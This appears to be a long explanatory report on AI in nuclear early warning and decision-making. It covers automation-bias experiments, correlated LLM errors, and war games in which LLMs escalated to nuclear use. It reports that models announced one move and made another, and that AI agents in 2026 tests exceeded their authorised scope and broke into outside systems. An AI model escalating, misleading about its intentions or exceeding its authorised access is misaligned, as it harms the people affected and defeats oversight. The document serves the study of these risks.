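Saalman covers only China, India and the United States, and she notes that country-by-country studies of AI and nuclear systems are still limited. The lack of a comparable survey for Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel is not evidence that they have no programmes.

Britain and France, like the United States, have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the pledge does not specify what software their command systems contain. The French company Thales makes an AI accelerator for the Rafale fighter that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Saalman reports that India's Rafales carry it, and France uses Rafales in its own nuclear force. Faster image processing helps a crew during a mission but does not directly affect the order to send the crew.

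Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to process battlefield data and recommend tactical actions in conventional war, according to Mishra and Reiner. The New Republic reports that Rhombus, an American company, uses AI to monitor Pakistan and North Korea. The company claims to have helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation. It also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. These cases don't show what AI Pakistan or North Korea has built.

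### The states compared

The table covers the four states with the most evidence. "Unclear" means that the public accounts do not settle the matter.

| Function | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Fielded launch detection and sensor fusion | Unclear | Radar and satellite software; nuclear role inferred | Unclear |
| Intelligence and planning | Tools in development; wider military use | AI planned for command systems | Software contracts and experiments; nuclear role inferred | Unclear |
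| Message routing | Stated aim | AI planned for communications | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cyber defence | Work under way in NC3 | Unclear | 2020 contract; nuclear role unclear | Unclear |
| Maintenance and production | Predictive maintenance; warhead work at laboratories | Unclear | Unclear | Missile production |
| Selecting or ordering nuclear use | None known | No AI system known; Perimeter partly automated | None known | None known |

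The American column is fuller partly because the United States publishes more. Saalman ranks US official coverage of AI and nuclear weapons first, with China's a distant second. The table therefore reflects openness as well as use, and cannot show which state has gone furthest in adopting AI.

### What secrecy hides

There is no public evidence of an AI system that selects or orders a nuclear response. The planning tools that Cotton wants would come closest to selecting one, since they would help produce the options a president chooses from. Perimeter comes closest to ordering one, but its design predates modern AI.

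Outsiders also lack the information to judge how much influence the existing tools have. Governments can say that a human is in the loop without revealing how often a warning program raises a false alarm, whether staff can still see the separate sensor readings, or how often staff overrule the software, and they do not normally publish these details.

Officials and companies also have reasons to present the technology selectively. A contractor may exaggerate what its product can do, while a government may want to look advanced to its adversaries and cautious to its public. Even direct observation can mislead, as it did in the 1984 Perimeter test, and a software change in a command post would be much harder to see than a rocket.

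## How can machine advice become the decision while a human still gives the order?

Under de facto delegation, a president still gives the order, but the software has in effect made the decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, automation bias can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who only observes what the AI has decided. States lack a shared understanding of these terms, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025).

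A machine's advice can become the decision when people trust it too readily, have no time to check it, or see only the facts and options it selects, or when several linked systems repeat one mistake. Most of the experiments study excessive trust. Their participants were cadets, pathologists and members of the public, so the results apply to nuclear officers and presidents only by analogy.

### Trusting the machine too much

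People with automation bias may follow wrong advice from a machine, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both an error in the automated aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

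An experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, tested how readily people defer to decision aids. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst, presented as a teammate, then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

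People who knew the least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as participants who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. These rates measure willingness to follow the advice, and following it was sometimes the right choice.

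Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), while the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, in a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

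The result gives some reassurance that soldiers do not simply obey software. But the cadets were volunteers from one course, and none was yet an officer. They took the survey three years after the public did, and AI tools had become much more familiar by then. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference between the two groups but cannot prove it. Their design also could not detect people who fail to act because a machine gives no alert.

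Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for one still in testing). It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but nuclear warning software would come with about the strongest assurances any software can have. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with those of varying accuracy. Operators could therefore find a system that has worked for twenty years the hardest to doubt when it fails.

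An unreviewed undergraduate thesis tested this in a setting closer to nuclear command. Its 113 participants decided whether to strike North Korea first in five imaginary crises. They had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, and two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI's risk assessment. After each of the first four crises, participants learnt whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked mild, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a strike. This put the participants who saw it in a position rather like Petrov's in 1983.

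Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had earlier seen the AI make an obvious mistake. The effect is large, but with 113 people in three groups it depends on a handful of decisions. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general.

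Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. Many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to check anything. Nuclear warning officers are also experts, but unlike a pathologist, who has seen thousands of real tumours, none of them has seen a real nuclear missile attack. They may know their equipment very well but have had no chance to learn how a true alarm differs from a false one.

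### Rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine output that deserves their trust. It can be just as deadly. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

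In nuclear command, distrusting machines is not always cautious, because it threatens both halves of the always/never rule. Officers who dismiss a true warning may deprive a leader of the chance to respond in time. If they dismiss a machine's finding that a signal is only sunlight or a faulty chip, they may send a false alarm up to the president. The *Vincennes* crew likewise fired after rejecting a reassuring reading.

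Kahn and colleagues report far more aversion than bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. About half of that advice should have been right, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, many of those cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The study is good evidence that cadets follow wrong advice less often than the public, but it does not establish how often either group refuses good advice.

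Horowitz and Kahn interpret the lower switching rate among people who know least about AI as mild aversion. That is plausible, though people who seldom follow advice that is often wrong may just be careful. The accuracy figures are more informative. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI were better at judging when to follow its advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

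Letting people see an AI fail could reduce automation bias but also make them reject its good advice. In the thesis experiment, participants who had seen the AI fail stopped following its bad advice, but they may have learnt either to check the AI or to ignore it. The experiment could not distinguish the two because the AI was always wrong in the final crisis. A fair test would include a second crisis in which the indicators looked mild but the AI's warning was true.

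### What an alert is worth

Someone who believes an alert may be credulous or sensible, depending on how likely the alert is to be true. That likelihood depends only partly on the quality of the sensor. The following example uses illustrative numbers that do not describe a real system.

Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alert in 0.1 per cent of periods without an attack, and the chance of an attack in each period is 1 in 10,000. A million periods would then contain 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. The other 999,900 periods would produce about 1,000 false alerts. Only 99 of about 1,100 alerts, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

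Now suppose a crisis has raised the prior chance of an attack to 1 in 100. A million such periods would contain 10,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 9,900, and 990,000 quiet periods, which would produce 990 false alerts. About 91 per cent of alerts would then indicate a real attack, even though the sensor and the signal are the same as before.

Both results come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

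chance of attack given an alert = (d × p) ÷ [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alert rate, and p is the prior chance of an attack. In the table, d is always 99 per cent.

| Prior chance of attack | False-alert rate | Chance that an alert means attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |

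The prior chance can matter more than the sensor's accuracy. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would move the first result only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, and even a tenfold cut in false alerts would raise it only to 50 per cent. But if officials believed the prior chance was 1 in 100 when it was 1 in 10,000, they would read a 9 per cent risk as 91 per cent.

A crisis can also make the sensor less reliable. Exercises, hurried troop movements or enemy jamming might raise the false-alert rate to 1 per cent, and the 91 per cent would fall to 50. Engineers can measure false alerts in peacetime, but nobody can measure the prior, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to count. It has to come from judgement, as when Petrov thought a sudden American attack unlikely. If software helps write the intelligence assessment, it influences the prior as well as the alert. A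 leader who sees only "91 per cent" cannot tell how much that figure depends on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

### Too little time to check

People can defer to a machine even without a bias toward trusting it, if they don't have time to check its assessment. An officer may want to see the raw radar data, telephone the sensor site and ask an analyst whether the enemy is holding an exercise, but have time for only one of these. The officer then has to pass on the machine's assessment or override it, with little evidence for either choice.

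Time pressure may also change how people use advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, wrong AI advice led experts to change a correct judgement. The time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, puts reliance on the AI at 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

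The AI also made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the damage from the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure increased reliance on machines in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others, so the evidence does not show that hurried people always defer. The lack of time to find a second source is a stronger reason for concern, because it would affect even an officer whose trust in the machine was perfectly calibrated.

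Higher stakes do not guarantee better use of advice either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but used the advice less appropriately than participants without that pressure. The risk of losing money is a poor proxy for the risk of starting a nuclear war, though, and a leader might refuse to act without certainty.

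### Choosing the facts and the options

Even a leader with an hour to think works from information that others have selected. Human staff have always done this filtering, but a leader can ask them what they left out. If software discards most of the data before anyone looks at it, the staff may not be able to answer.

Early warning is one example. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. If it works, operators can concentrate on credible threats. But operators who never see the rejected tracks cannot notice when the software rejects a real missile.

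Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes the same problem in safety reviews of civil nuclear technology. When a system flags nothing, reviewers take this as evidence that nothing is wrong, though the system may have missed a problem because of detection limits or gaps in its training data. Stein also argues that routinely seeing an AI's output before forming their own view changes how people review, and that they find it hard to notice the change in themselves. His presentation includes no measurements, but it points to a limit of the aircraft experiments, in which participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Officers who start from an automated display have no earlier answer of their own to defend, so they may defer more often than the cadets did.

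Ranked options can also narrow a decision. Suppose software offers a president three strikes in order of expected success. He can choose freely among them without learning that his staff could have prepared a fourth option, such as dispersing the bombers and waiting for radar confirmation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists such framing effects, along with automation bias and compressed decision cycles, among the ways military AI could erode deliberation while people remain formally in the loop. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, goes further, arguing that decision-support software may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, but its abstract presents no data for this.

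Leaders may not know that a machine made the selection, since AI outside NC3 can also contribute to nuclear briefings. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

However, human judgment without AI is a poor standard of comparison because it is also prone to serious error. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear states close to catastrophe. A human adviser who has settled on a theory of the enemy will also leave out facts that contradict it.

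### When one model's output becomes another's evidence

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon strategy published in 2022, aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services and use AI to interpret the incoming data. Integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Shanahan warns that an error in one model could cascade through such connections, and that small mistakes could have disproportionate effects.

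The illustrative sensor shows how this might happen. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, one alert raises it to 9 per cent. A second alert from an equally good sensor raises it to 99 per cent, provided the two sensors make their errors independently. But the second warning might instead come from an intelligence model that rates the risk as high because its inputs include the first sensor's alert. A commander who gives that warning the weight of a second sensor's alert will count one alert twice and put the probability at 99 per cent, when the evidence still supports only 9 per cent.

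In the thesis experiment, two language models also faced the final crisis, ten times in each condition. Neither launched without the AI's risk assessment. With an assessment from the previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the strike by calling the warning data themselves high-risk and did not mention the assessment. Both models are now old, and ten runs are very few. If newer models did the same, a second AI could repeat a false alarm in what looks like an independent reading of the evidence.

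Separate models can also make the same mistake without exchanging data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Consulting all three models therefore added little to consulting one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 60 per cent on another. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often.

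The pattern also appears in smaller models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. These tests used general questions, and software that reads radar signals might behave differently, but they suggest that buying models from several companies does not guarantee independent advice.

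People find it hard to reject advice when several machines agree on it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which 348 people made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then saw advice from one or more AIs. When three AIs unanimously contradicted a participant's correct answer, participants kept that answer in only 21 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When one AI disagreed with the wrong majority, participants kept their correct answer in 60 to 75 per cent of cases. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and all came from a single set of models trained on the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

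### Could AI give leaders more time and better grounds for doubt?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it can improve the process. Agahi suggests that it could combine sources faster, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and spot readings that indicate a faulty sensor. The false alarms of 1980 support her argument, because software that compared the displays at different command centres could have flagged immediately that the missile counts did not match.

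Better software could reduce the danger even if people trusted it too much. Suppose again that AI cuts false alerts by 90 per cent, and that its good record raises the share of false alerts people act on from 9 to 31 per cent, roughly the difference in the thesis experiment. People would still act on about two-thirds fewer false alerts. That share would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, which is impossible if it already exceeds 10 per cent. Automation bias alone is therefore a weak argument against a much more accurate system. The calculation fails if accuracy in peacetime does not carry over to a crisis, when the signals are unfamiliar and an enemy may be trying to deceive the software.

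Whether leaders get more time depends on what the military does with the minutes AI saves. Software that confirms a launch two minutes sooner gives the president two more minutes only if the procedure reserves them for him. His staff could use them to prepare more strike options, or planners could come to rely on a shorter timeline.

Some designs would give leaders better grounds for doubting a machine's advice. The display could show satellite and radar readings separately, and put each one's false-alert rate and the assumed prior next to any combined figure. Staff could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Briefings could label each statement with the sensor it came from, so that nobody counts an alert twice. A separately trained model could look for reasons an alert might be false, since a single dissenting AI helped people keep their correct answers in Tsuchiya and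 Baba's experiment. However, when five AIs split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy.

Most of these checks take time themselves, so they would be of little use to a leader who intends to launch on warning.

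## Does more capable AI make a larger role in nuclear decisions safer or only more tempting?

More capable AI would probably make some parts of nuclear warning and planning safer, but it would also give governments more reason to rely on AI in a nuclear crisis, even though nobody can test it in a real one beforehand. Which effect matters more depends on the task. People can build up a long record of how often software correctly recognises sunlight on a cloud, but not of how well it advises a president on retaliation.

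### What better models could improve

Nearly all of an early-warning system's signals come from things other than nuclear attacks, such as space launches, missile tests, sunlit clouds and faults in the system itself. Developers can usually find out afterwards what caused each signal, so they have plenty of training examples. A more capable model should combine sources faster and be better at identifying the causes of false alarms, including unusual ones that a rule-based program would pass along as warnings.

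Planners could use a capable model to look for flaws in their plans. It might find that two supposedly independent orders rely on the same radio relay, or that a planned strike would send missiles over a third nuclear state. Staff have time to check such findings before a crisis, so a wrong one does little harm.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers expert opinion but no measurements. It describes a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 specialists discussed these uses. They thought AI might be less risky in weapons research but could be extremely dangerous in decision support. The federation suggests starting with maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verifying agreements and the search for software vulnerabilities. It also wants to stop "function creep", in which software used for such work moves into more sensitive decisions.

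Success with AI is most likely to become a temptation through function creep, in which a system used for one task is gradually given others. Suppose an intelligence staff uses an LLM for two years to summarise intercepted messages, and checks show that 99 per cent of the summaries are accurate. In a crisis, a commander asks the same model whether the enemy is preparing to launch. Its record on summaries doesn't show whether it can answer that question, but automation bias makes people likely to trust the answer anyway.

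Institutions also add pressure to adopt AI. The federation notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats adoption as a race. But one panellist at the meeting argued that slowness can calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides time and restrains them.

### What capability alone does not remove

The lack of real attacks to learn from limits any model, however capable. Suppose a warning model detects all of 3,000 simulated attacks. Under a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of trials without a failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so the developers can be 95 per cent confident that the model would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks of the same kind. But the simulations reflect engineers' beliefs about how an enemy would attack. If those beliefs are wrong, running more simulations based on them will make the developers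 more confident without correcting the error.

A system trained on plenty of data can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the Soviet satellites' earlier recordings might not have given a model any instance of the alignment that caused Petrov's false alarm. In a war, some sensors would be damaged or jammed while many conventional missiles were in flight. Models trained on more varied data often cope better with new situations, but nobody can measure in advance how well they would cope with such a war.

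An enemy would look for conditions in which the model fails. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time offers little protection if an opponent can find the cases it gets wrong and reproduce them at will. The opponent might disguise an attack as a test, or a third party might fake an attack to set two rivals against each other. Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, since a model that can find vulnerabilities in a state's own software can also look for them in an enemy's.

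AI agents can exceed their limits even when no enemy interferes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. These incidents do not imply that an AI could launch a missile, because a properly isolated military system has no internet connection to exploit, software that only classifies radar tracks has no tools for anything else, and crews still have to authenticate an order. But some of the test environments were less isolated than the companies had believed, so engineers have to verify that a military system is isolated and check again as agents get better at finding gaps.

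A more capable model is not necessarily easier to understand. An LLM can explain its advice fluently, but the explanation may not describe what produced it. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tried to see more of what produced models' decisions in a set of war games by making them write down their assessment of a crisis before choosing a move.

### The King's College London war games

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran 21 games in which LLMs played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against itself.

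Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to score them.

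The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had an announced deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. Moves on the nuclear rungs carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised them by one to three rungs, and the opponent did not know that the increase was unintended.

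Payne wanted one rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but it also gave players a reason to use one early. Until either player had done so, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a threat against military forces.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne uses the study's widely quoted figure, 95 per cent, for two different counts. Both sides reached at least nuclear signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. At least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which he describes as tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent of games.

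Secondary accounts differ because they use different counts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first count in its headline but quotes Payne giving the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one weapon exploded in 20 of the 21 games.

The second count may include games in which no weapon exploded, because two of the rungs above 450 are only threats, one to strike major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic attack. Payne reports that players made strategic threats three times before anyone had used a weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and no weapon was used afterward, the count of games with actual use would be 17. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike that no model had chosen.

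Nuclear use looks more frequent when counted by game than by move. By Payne's tally, models chose rung 450 or higher 28 times before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on every final turn, the total would be about 70 of roughly 650 moves, or 11 per cent.

The next table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each of four levels on the ladder. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

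| Rung | Meaning | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 | Threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

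### Restraint that did not last

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached rung 450 in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, but won six of its eight deadline games. The deadline games also used more alarming scenarios, including one about an imminent first strike, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenarios. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were so few games.

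Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a model by its record in calmer conditions. The other models made this mistake about GPT-5.2. On the final turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted an all-out conventional effort. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into all-out war. Military staff who had seen a model give restrained advice in exercises could misjudge it in the same way.

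The models' written reasoning only partly predicted their actions. Claude explained that it would threaten cities without attacking them, and it never went further. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but did little to reverse it. A leader who read those explanations would have had a fair idea of Claude's limit but might have expected GPT-5.2 to act more forcefully than it did.

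No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any of them took, in 6.9 per cent of moves, was to return its forces to their original positions. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder for models to learn than escalation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, concession gave up ground in a contest for territory. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear strike partly by noting that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)".

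### The 2024 experiment and what has changed since

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an earlier set of war games with five models from 2023. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each nation could take several actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

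All five models escalated at first, even from the neutral start, and built up their armed forces. In some runs, escalation rose by more than 50 per cent in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare, however. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat they made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions.

GPT-4-Base was the exception, with nuclear attacks making up about 7 per cent of its actions. It once explained a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It had presumably learnt much the same about nuclear strategy as the trained version, so the later training probably accounts for most of the difference, although the base model also saw less of the game's history. Developers therefore have to train models to show restraint, which does not come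 automatically with knowledge or capability. Payne's deadline games suggest that even trained restraint may not hold in every setting.

Models have since become much better at sustained strategy. In Payne's games they anticipated and misled their opponents. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of the escalation ladder, but in the middle range it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Such skill might help a planner anticipate deception, but it did not make the model cautious.

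The two studies do not show that models have become more warlike. Rivera and colleagues counted nuclear attacks as a share of all actions, while Payne counted games in which at least one player crossed a given escalation threshold. Payne also put two rivals in a direct contest for territory, whereas many of the earlier simulations began in peace. A fair comparison would require running old and new models through the same game.

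### From a war game to advice for a leader

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that LLMs already help to shape human strategists' discussions. His games are weak evidence of how LLMs would advise strategists, because the models played leaders and their choices took effect immediately.

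*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to the task of an adviser. It asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 situations, 76 of them crises. In a crisis, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffled the options and collected about 380,000 answers. The work came from the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies building LLM-based military decision systems for the US government.

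Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its crisis answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which makes it possible to compare them more directly. It made about 20 moves per appearance in Payne's games. If it had chosen nuclear use on 2 per cent of moves, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one such choice would have been:

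1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

It actually reached rung 450 in 64 per cent of its appearances. Counting by game therefore explains part of the gap. Payne also included some threats, which may explain a little more. The rest probably comes from the setting, since the benchmark had no opponent, score or sequence of moves.

Even the benchmark's models gave unstable advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A president's staff who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Developers could reduce the variation by changing a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, but this would not make the advice better. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

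The models' advice also changed with details of the question. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A change that depends on language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

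The prompts in Payne's games sometimes strongly encouraged nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Claude noticed that its briefing elsewhere described the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and opened by pulling back. The scenario is a useful test because a real leader might also receive an alarming, one-sided briefing, but it cannot show how often models would recommend a strike if given more balanced information.

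Nuclear strikes in the games destroyed military forces, but the scoring also left out dead civilians, ruined cities and what allies would think. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily automated war games led to nuclear use more often, possibly because the computer models omitted such consequences. An adviser instructed to protect a population might therefore behave differently from a player trying to win territory.

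The models also had no human team around them. In a government, officials could challenge the intelligence, ask for another option or telephone the other side before the president decided. Jensen and colleagues tested one small part of this by letting models reject all the listed options, which the models did in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives mostly combined existing options or attached conditions to them, and only one of the 40 had a nuclear element. A fixed list of options can therefore leave out a suggestion that a real adviser would want to make.

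Payne's games had no human players, so nobody knows whether 95 per cent is unusually high. People competing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Jensen and colleagues cite a US-China war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues also report that people tend to be more cautious than models in similar games. The evidence suggests that models may escalate more readily than people, but no experiment described here has tested both in the same nuclear crisis.

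### Studying escalation without handing over authority

LLMs could still be useful for studying how nuclear crises develop. Governments have few historical cases to learn from, and war games with experienced people are slow and expensive. Researchers can use a model to simulate the same crisis thousands of times while changing one condition, such as the deadline or the state of communications. If a run produces a path to war that planners had overlooked, the model does not have to be reliable to help, because the planners have time to judge for themselves whether the path is plausible.

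Leo Keay makes this case in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He gives AI models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then runs hundreds of simulated conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, before their survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually remained limited, and the wars mostly ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay treats similar conclusions from exercises with people as support for the result, but he had also drawn on such exercises in designing the simulations, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

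Keay says he wants to explore possibilities, not predict events. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants to go further in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He opposes giving AI authority over military action, but thinks commanders should use it during a conflict to estimate how an enemy would react. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and a model then estimates a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

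Such figures would be very useful if they were accurate, and Peters argues that if AI can predict enemy reactions better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". But that is hard to test. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 2 per cent of the days to which they give a 2 per cent chance of rain, but there is no comparable set of wars between nuclear powers. A commander might still find 2 per cent more persuasive than an analyst's statement that an attack on Hawaii is unlikely but possible, even if the model's estimate was no better founded.

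## Why might fear of a disarming strike lead a state to automate retaliation?

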